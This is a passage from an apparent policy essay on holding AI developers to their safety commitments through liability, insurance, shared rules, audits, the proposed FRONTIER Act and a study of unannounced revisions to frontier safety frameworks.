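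If a developer broke a promise to pause, the victim of an attack that used its model could easily show that the model would not have been available otherwise. But the developer could argue in court that the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. This is the marginal-risk argument that companies use to justify weaker safeguards.

How a developer releases a model also affects what a victim can prove. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs of its use. If the company publishes the weights instead, victims may never find out which model an attacker used. Liability can therefore reward publishing the weights, the riskier kind of release, although under negligence a court could treat that choice as careless in itself.

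### When the harm is larger than the developer can pay

Even perfect courts cannot collect money that a developer does not have. In the $2 billion example, full liability costs the developer $0.5 billion in expectation, because it has only $50 billion to lose. Weil, writing in Noema, makes the same point about bankruptcy.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here, because under negligence a careful company can escape a bankrupting judgment. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose among three levels of safety. The table shows what each level would cost, assuming that a court would accept the advanced level as reasonable care.

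| Safety level | Price | Chance of disaster | Expected cost to everyone | Cost to developer, strict liability | Cost to developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

The developer picks the basic level under strict liability and the advanced level under negligence, so Ramakrishnan is right that the rule matters. But neither rule gets it to choose the comprehensive level, which is best for everyone together. If the court demanded that level, the developer would go back to the basic one and risk bankruptcy, since $60 million is less than $200 million. The same problem arises with the $1 billion safeguard in the other example, which would save the developer at most $0.5 billion under negligence and $0.45 billion under strict liability.

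Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes to close this gap with punitive damages, payments beyond what the victim lost. After a smaller accident for which the developer can afford to pay, a court would add these damages to charge the developer for having risked a much larger accident.

In the $2 billion example, the developer ignores $4.5 billion of the expected harm. Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $1 billion of damage. If a court would add $45 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer's expected cost rises by $4.5 billion and the release is no longer profitable. If the chance of the smaller accident were only 5%, the court would need to award $90 billion, which is more than the developer has. The proposal therefore works only if accidents the developer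 can afford to pay for are much more likely than catastrophes.

It could also lead a developer to prevent smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller accident would also reduce the larger risk. A court would have to estimate how much those precautions reduce the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

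Existing law is a further obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 45 times the loss. A legislature could make punitive damages easier to get, but it could not remove a constitutional limit. Perhaps for this reason, Weil does not rely on punitive damages alone. Harvard College's notice of a talk he gave in February 2026 describes a framework that also includes strict liability and compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities.

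### How compulsory insurance changes the decision

Insurance makes the developer pay a premium now for a possible loss that it could never pay itself. A fair premium equals the expected payout, so if the chance of disaster is 1%, each $100 billion of cover costs $1 billion.

| Release without the safeguard | Premium | Expected loss the developer still bears | Net value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
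| Full liability, no insurance | None | $0.5bn | +$1.5bn |
| Compulsory cover of $100bn | $1bn | $0.5bn | +$0.5bn |
| Compulsory cover of $500bn | $5bn | None | −$3bn |

Requiring the developer to carry more than $150 billion of insurance would make the release unprofitable, so requiring full cover would stop it. With only $100 billion of cover, the developer would still go ahead, because the remaining $400 billion of losses would bankrupt it and it ignores most of what it couldn't pay.

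Now suppose the insurer charges less if the developer buys the $1 billion safeguard, which cuts the chance of disaster to 0.1%. With full cover, the premium falls from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. The developer buys the safeguard, releases the model and still makes $0.5 billion. With only $100 billion of cover, the safeguard saves the developer $1.35 billion, which is still more than it costs. In this example, a developer that had dropped its commitment to the safeguard would restore it for financial reasons once it had to carry more than about $61 billion of cover.

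That result depends on the insurer checking the safeguard and adjusting the premium. If the $100 billion policy cost the same with or without the safeguard, the safeguard would save the developer only $0.45 billion, and the developer would not use it.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company that knows someone else will pay has less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. To prevent losses, the insurer can charge careful clients less, make clients pay part of each loss, inspect them, require safety standards, refuse coverage, or fund safety research.

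Insurers have helped make cars safer. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Cyber insurance has been less successful. It took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify clients' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers could price the risk of an attack but do little to make clients reduce it.

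Trout expects insurers to help most with rare disasters that hurt third parties, since customers put little pressure on a company to prevent them. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence lead AI developers to take too little care, and that both would affect an insurer less. He is less worried that the largest developers will be unable to pay, because they control enormous assets. That is fair for companies far richer than the one in the example, but a developer could lose much of its market value after a catastrophe.

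Competition among insurers can undo these benefits, since an insurer may win clients by charging too little and asking few questions. Trout therefore recommends a single specialized insurer for the major developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators have. Developers would have to buy cover for catastrophes but not for routine losses. They could not meet this requirement with a captive, an insurer that a business sets up to cover only itself, because no outsider would have money at stake. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the idea, although his employer did not fund the research.

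Unlike most laws, an insurer could also respond when a developer withdraws a safety commitment. Underwriters have begun to ask AI companies for test results and descriptions of human oversight, and *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Help Net Security, 2026) warns that an insurer may later treat such statements as warranties and use them to deny a claim. A developer that dropped a safeguard it had described to its insurer might therefore lose its cover. That risk would give the developer a good reason to keep the safeguard, but if the developer dropped it anyway, victims could lose the insurance money meant for them. A compulsory scheme would work better if the insurer had to pay victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

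### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

Insurers spent much of 2026 trying to avoid covering AI risks. A standard exclusion for harm from generative AI became available for general liability policies on January 1. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, CSIS reports. By midyear, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* (2026). Insurers may not use the exclusions they file; AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its own.

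The standard AI exclusions remove cover for the injuries that third parties are most likely to sue over. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* (2026) describes one that excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Ordinary policies typically exclude acts of war, nuclear harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not pay for many of the worst cases even without an AI exclusion.

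Some insurers instead offer AI cover. In June, CFC added explicit AI cover to seven types of policy. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* (2026) reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and that insurers often run simulations to see how often a model fails before they cover it. These tests amount to an outside audit. But Bloomberg Law found that some of the new policies exclude systems the client cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

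The largest developers cannot buy nearly as much cover as they might need. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover by October 2025. In the example, a policy of that size would cost $3 million and would not affect the decision to release. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the same IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* (2026).

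Trout estimates that no company in any industry has more than $20 billion of commercial liability cover. With that much cover, the safeguard in the example would be worth $0.63 billion to the developer, still less than it costs. Limits are low partly because a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of insured businesses at once, so an insurer cannot count on premiums from unaffected clients to pay for the losses.

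Governments could cover losses that private insurers cannot absorb, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for them. If the government provided this cover for free, developers could again ignore the largest risks. Trout has suggested that the government charge premiums based on risk and spend the money on safety, which would work much like a tax on dangerous models. Officials would then have to estimate the chance of disaster, and the decision to release a model would depend on their estimate. If they put the chance at 0.3% instead of 1%, $500 billion of cover would cost $1.5 billion instead of $5 billion, and the release would go ahead.

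## The case for common rules that no developer can leave

If officials can estimate the chance of a disaster well enough to price insurance, they could use the same estimate to limit what developers may release. Some people prefer this approach because they think voluntary promises were never the right tool. A company can delete a limit it wrote for itself, so they want governments to bind all competing developers to a limit that none of them can change alone.

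### Why a shared rule changes the calculation

Common rules counter the argument developers give for dropping commitments. Anthropic said it could not usefully stop while competitors carried on, but under a common rule the competitors would have to stop too. Suppose two evenly matched developers can each buy the $1 billion safeguard from the earlier example, which reduces the buyer's own expected loss by $0.45 billion. If only one buys it, that developer loses $2 billion of profit to the other, which can release sooner and charge less. The table shows one developer's result relative to the case where neither buys the safeguard.

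| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | −$0.55bn | −$2.55bn |
| Developer drops it | +$2bn | $0 |

The developer is $2.55 billion better off without the safeguard, whatever its rival does. If a rule binds both, the safeguard costs each only $0.55 billion. A developer whose leaders care somewhat about harm to outsiders might accept the smaller cost but not the larger one, so it can sincerely ask for a common rule while refusing to act alone. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead rival companies, supported the idea.

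But developers that cared only about profit would both vote against the rule to save the remaining $0.55 billion, even though each safeguard removes $4.5 billion of expected harm overall. So an agreement among competitors can end the race between them but still leave outsiders with too little protection. Someone who answers to third parties has to set the limit, or at least be able to reject a weak one.

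### Who sets the limit and who enforces it

The main designs on offer in December 2026 give these powers to different people.

| Design | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who may grant an exception | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | The body, with federal agencies | Not specified | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires | Each company | Nothing |
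| Illinois audit law | Each company, in its framework | An independent auditor, yearly | Each company, by revising its framework | It breaks state law |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Federal officials set minimum requirements for frameworks | A yearly auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | Officials, by raising the size thresholds | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day |
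| US pre-release access | Federal officials, by unpublished criteria | Federal officials | Federal officials | Nothing formally, though officials have other powers |
| Paris Call | Nobody | Outside testers, in some cases | Each signatory | Nothing |

### A self-regulator on the Wall Street model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded organization that polices US brokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of its funding. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, then test those models for dangerous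 abilities, such as hacking, and for signs of deception.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger were serious enough. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that Amodei instead favored a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that would have the power from its first day to block a release.

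In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026), Hassabis said he hoped to have the proposed watchdog running before the end of the year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began discussing it, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that its enforcement powers were still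 undefined.

According to a Chinese account of the plan, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), the authority would specify how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made. That could help settle disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI interpreted its own wording. But the organizers did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models.

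The authority would also lack FINRA's main source of power. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI company could leave the new authority and keep selling its models.

### Voluntary and compulsory audits

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page accord with Trump. He called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company is supposed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team and an external auditor check those controls, and have a board committee make sure problems get fixed. The accord contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit,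 *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

The accord was still a change for the administration. Its officials had distrusted outside evaluators, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, had dismissed their assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The board reviews are also set for January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). But a company could withdraw from these safety commitments too, as Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

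A law can at least make the audit compulsory. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants required audits for every frontier developer, argued in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. Illinois's annual audits will begin in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). These audits can't prevent a developer from dropping a commitment, because the auditor compares the company's conduct with whatever its framework currently requires.

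### Independent verification under the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further for the largest companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. A new official in the Commerce Department would license these verifiers.

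The safeguards are adequate only if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. In the earlier example, this means counting the benefits and harms to everyone, not just to the developer. A company that deleted a safeguard from its framework would therefore still have to satisfy the verifier. But the verifier would have to rely on uncertain estimates, and a very useful model could pass despite a large risk.

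The verifier would have full access to the developer's records and staff and would report at least every six months. If new information overturned an earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate, the verifier would have to report within seven days. The developer would then have to describe its planned response, but the July text does not clearly require it to follow the verifier's recommendations, so it could reply that it planned to do nothing. On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions that would let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, Broadband Breakfast reported.

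The July text does let the government stop a model in an emergency. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. This power is close to an enforceable pause commitment, but it requires imminent danger, whereas Anthropic's original promise applied whenever its safeguards fell behind.

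The bill was still far from becoming law in December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and called the process "frustratingly slow". The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. On November 29, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the full text of Trahan's revision was not yet public.

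Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has made a more radical proposal, which would require each AI company to hold a federal charter that comes up for renewal every ten years. A company could not leave this system and stay in business, and federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

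### Government access before release

The US government already examines some models before release. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can voluntarily give it access up to 30 days before the public can use a model. Scripps News called the system opaque because the administration had not published which models qualify or how the review works. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding those details.

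Early access gives officials time to find a danger, warn possible victims and fix vulnerable systems, but it does not by itself set a limit on risk. Outsiders do not know what level of risk would lead officials to object, and a developer can decline to take part. Hassabis's plan would add a test with a pass mark and eventually a ban on releasing models that fail.

### International agreement

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 9, 2026) is the most recent agreement that includes both governments and developers. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six signatory countries: Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when something goes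 wrong.

The Paris Call sets no common risk limits and no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments of 2024, which required companies to set their own thresholds. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most advanced AI, Stan reported, but they have not agreed on a rule that would bind developers.

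### Capture, delay and developers abroad

Large companies may write common rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, CNA reported. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws that Congress might copy. Expensive requirements could keep out smaller rivals, but the FRONTIER Act's thresholds mostly address this, since only companies with billions in revenue would need a verifier.

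The requirements could also be too weak to protect outsiders, and exempting small companies would not prevent that. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer would choose and pay its verifier, which might have only a few possible clients and good reason to keep them happy. A verifier could lose its license for approving unsafe models, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Having officials assign verifiers to developers would reduce this problem.

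A weak federal law could reduce the protection people already have. The July text would bar states from adding their own requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk, and it targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision would leave stronger state laws in place. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year override of state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Technology companies reply that they need one national standard and that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

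Rules may also arrive too late. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on March 1, 2027, the regulations for licensing verifiers would be due at the end of August. If the first verifier got its license that December, the largest developers would have until December 2028 to hire one. Anthropic's leaders thought in February 2026 that their models might need protection from state-backed thieves within two years, which is before that deadline. The bill would also let officials raise the threshold of 10^26 operations that defines a frontier model, but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

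Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill as flexible because it does not write detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers could update their methods as models change. Hassabis similarly wants his standards body to revise its tests about every three months. Standards could then change more quickly once a system exists, but Congress still has to create it.

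Developers abroad are the hardest problem, because the argument about acting alone applies to countries as well as companies. If American rules slow American developers, a Chinese company with weaker safeguards may take the lead. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that in July, when support for Hassabis's plan was growing, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that shocked the industry. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, a long pause that bound only American companies could erase that lead.

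A rule can do some good without binding everyone. In the earlier example of five developers, the yearly chance of catastrophe is 4.9% if all five relax their safeguards and 1.8% if only one does. But a terrorist would need only one developer with relaxed safeguards, so foreign developers weaken the case for national rules against misuse much more than the case for rules against accidents.

Governments can also reach some foreign developers by controlling access to their own markets. Hassabis would apply the same test to every frontier model released in the US, wherever its developer is based. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a similar proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. This would give foreign companies a commercial reason to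 comply, but it would not stop a company that sells mainly at home or one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

### When the government pushes against a limit

Common rules protect third parties only if governments want developers to have limits, and the US government has punished a developer for insisting on them. Anthropic kept its limits on military use of Claude, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which allows it to exclude a supplier from military contracts.

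Courts have reached different results under two laws. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

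The government has a serious argument that an army cannot easily depend on a tool its supplier might change in the middle of an operation, and that voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to decide how to defend the country. But a developer needs the same influence over its models to keep many of its safety commitments, such as blocking dangerous uses or withdrawing a faulty model. If other agencies and courts adopt the majority's reasoning, a developer could lose government business because it kept the ability to honor those commitments.

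The government used its power in the opposite direction on June 12, when the Commerce Department invoked export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. These episodes show that officials can restrict a model within days, which weakens the objection that governments are always too slow. Without a published standard, however, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are responding to a danger or pressuring a company they dislike.

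The FRONTIER Act would restrict this kind of discretion. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders. They would have to give written reasons for an order and defend it in court if the developer challenged it. But the bill would not have protected Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

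## Can outsiders see that a commitment has been weakened?

Customers, courts, insurers and governments can respond to a weakened commitment only if someone notices the change. A monitor can detect a withdrawal by comparing the old text with the new one, and a breach by comparing the current text with the developer's conduct. To judge whether a developer rewrote a promise because it could not keep it, the monitor needs both texts and a record of the developer's conduct, all with dates.

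Outsiders needed all three in a case from 2025. In February, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July, it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. In August, it published the final framework without those thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (the usual summary of a model's tests), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI could reply that a draft is not yet a promise. But someone who had read only the August framework would not have known to ask about the missing thresholds.

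Developers can also change old texts without notice. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found nine framework files that developers had changed without changing the version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but in March 2025 Meta made two significant changes to version 1.1 of its framework. One narrowed the whole framework from models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones to only those that exceed them. Two people who downloaded version 1.1 two months apart could therefore have different rules.

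### Measuring silent revisions

A silent revision is a material change that the developer does not identify in its own account of the revision. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how common silent revisions are. Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, along with nine related documents and every changelog or announcement the developers had published about a revision. Only seven of the developers had more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 individual commitments, including new ones, across twelve of their revisions.

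For each existing commitment, Zhu recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength is not.

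Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's account. A change is announced if a reader of that account alone would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. A general statement is enough if it clearly identifies a group of commitments and says which way they moved. If the account names the subject but not the direction or substance, the change is partly announced. If it does neither, the change is silent. This gives two rates:

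Strict silent revision rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, made 21 material changes. Microsoft announced 3 of them in its changelog, partly announced 5 and left out 13. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partly announced ones, is 18 of 21, or 86%. The lenient rate, which counts only those left out entirely, is 13 of 21, or 62%.

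| Revision | Type of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (Oct 2024) | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (Apr 2025) | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (Sept 2025) | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (Feb 2026) | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
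| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (Feb 2026) | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (Apr 2026) | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (Apr 2026) | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict reading, 252 of the 392 material changes were silent. On the lenient reading, 118 were.

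The other four revisions Zhu traced were xAI's, and they have no rate because xAI published no account of them. In one of them, from June 2026, xAI replaced its 50% limit on lying in an honesty test with a general standard of acceptable risk. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%. On the other hand, the table leaves out five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. The 64% therefore covers only eight revisions and is not an industry average.

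### What the developers left out

For about a third of the material changes, the developer said which subject had changed but not how. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as a substantial acceleration in AI progress, such as to twice the 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 it removed the number and the dates, leaving only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Its announcement said it had sharpened such definitions.

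OpenAI left other changes out of the twelve-item changelog for its 2025 framework. For example, it had committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models before release, but the 2025 version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion.

In October 2024, version 2 of Anthropic's policy replaced the company's promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind with a promise to reduce the risk promptly through interim measures. Zhu found nothing in the changelog that identified this change. Version 2 also weakened the pause commitment through the exception for careless rivals. The commitment had not disappeared, since version 2.2 still required a pause in training if security was not ready.

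Anthropic's account of its February 2026 rewrite ran to more than 14,000 words and openly explained why the company was making the biggest change, dropping the commitment. But on the strict reading, the account failed to identify 58 of the 86 material changes. For instance, it did not mention that Anthropic would no longer keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

### Which way the changes went

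Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Zhu counts a change that both strengthens and weakens a commitment as a weakening, but excluding those changes lowers the share only to 70%. Including the 173 commitments that developers added lowers it further, to just under half of all material changes. Counting changes cannot show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a promise to pause may matter more than ten promises to report.

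Developers were also less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Developers therefore omitted weakenings entirely about as often as strengthenings, but they more often named the subject of a weakening without saying which way the commitment had changed. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe additions.

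Developers' accounts of their changes were no clearer after California's SB 53 began requiring them to justify material changes in January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions published before the law took effect (92 of 153 changes) and 67% for the five published afterward (160 of 239). Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, and one of the later five was Anthropic's rewrite of a policy that the company treats as voluntary.

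### How reliable the figures are

A version of Claude first coded all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to only one change. Zhu then ran the model three more times and re-examined the 249 entries on which any run disagreed. After this and a further review, the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously a reader interprets vague changelog lines.

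Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. A common minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and both scored 0.92 on what kind of change it was. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. Most of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. But the effect was small, since the sample's strict rate was 52% and 55% under the models' codes and 58% under Zhu's.

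Zhu, who wrote the rules and had a hypothesis to test, was the only person who coded the changes without relying on a model. The models were all made by Anthropic, whose revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Nothing suggests that their coding favored the company, but independent human coders would be a valuable check.

The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a whole section counts as announced whenever the developer announced any change in it, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The broad finding that developers' accounts are seriously incomplete is more reliable than any exact percentage.

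### A duty to list each change

SB 53 requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the European Code of Practice requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A developer can meet both requirements without identifying every commitment it altered. For example, Microsoft wrote in its changelog that it was adjusting its "update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That gives a reason, but readers can't learn from it that Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve.

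Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft would then have had to write that the longest permitted gap between reviews had doubled, which makes the commitment weaker. Such a list would take little work, because the developer already has both texts and knows what it changed.

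The best evidence for the proposal comes from Anthropic's small revision of its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. The revision contained five material changes, and Anthropic's redline marked all of them. The two written summaries published with the redline did not disclose two of the five, on the strict reading. Zhu also found that accounts with more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates (a correlation of −0.58), while length had a weaker correlation (−0.24). But the first correlation shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is measured relative to the number of changes. The argument for a complete list therefore rests less on these correlations than on the fact that such a list omits no changes.

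Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy the duty. That seems too generous, because a redline does not state whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment, and Anthropic published nothing that gave this information for two of its five changes. A redline of a complete rewrite would also mark almost every line. Readers need the list as well as the redline.

Outsiders also need the old versions. Anthropic publishes a changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to satisfy SB 53. By the time Zhu collected the files, the company had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so nobody outside could check the changelog against them. A developer could still describe a weakening as a clarification, but that would be a specific statement that a regulator could test.

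### Who keeps watch now

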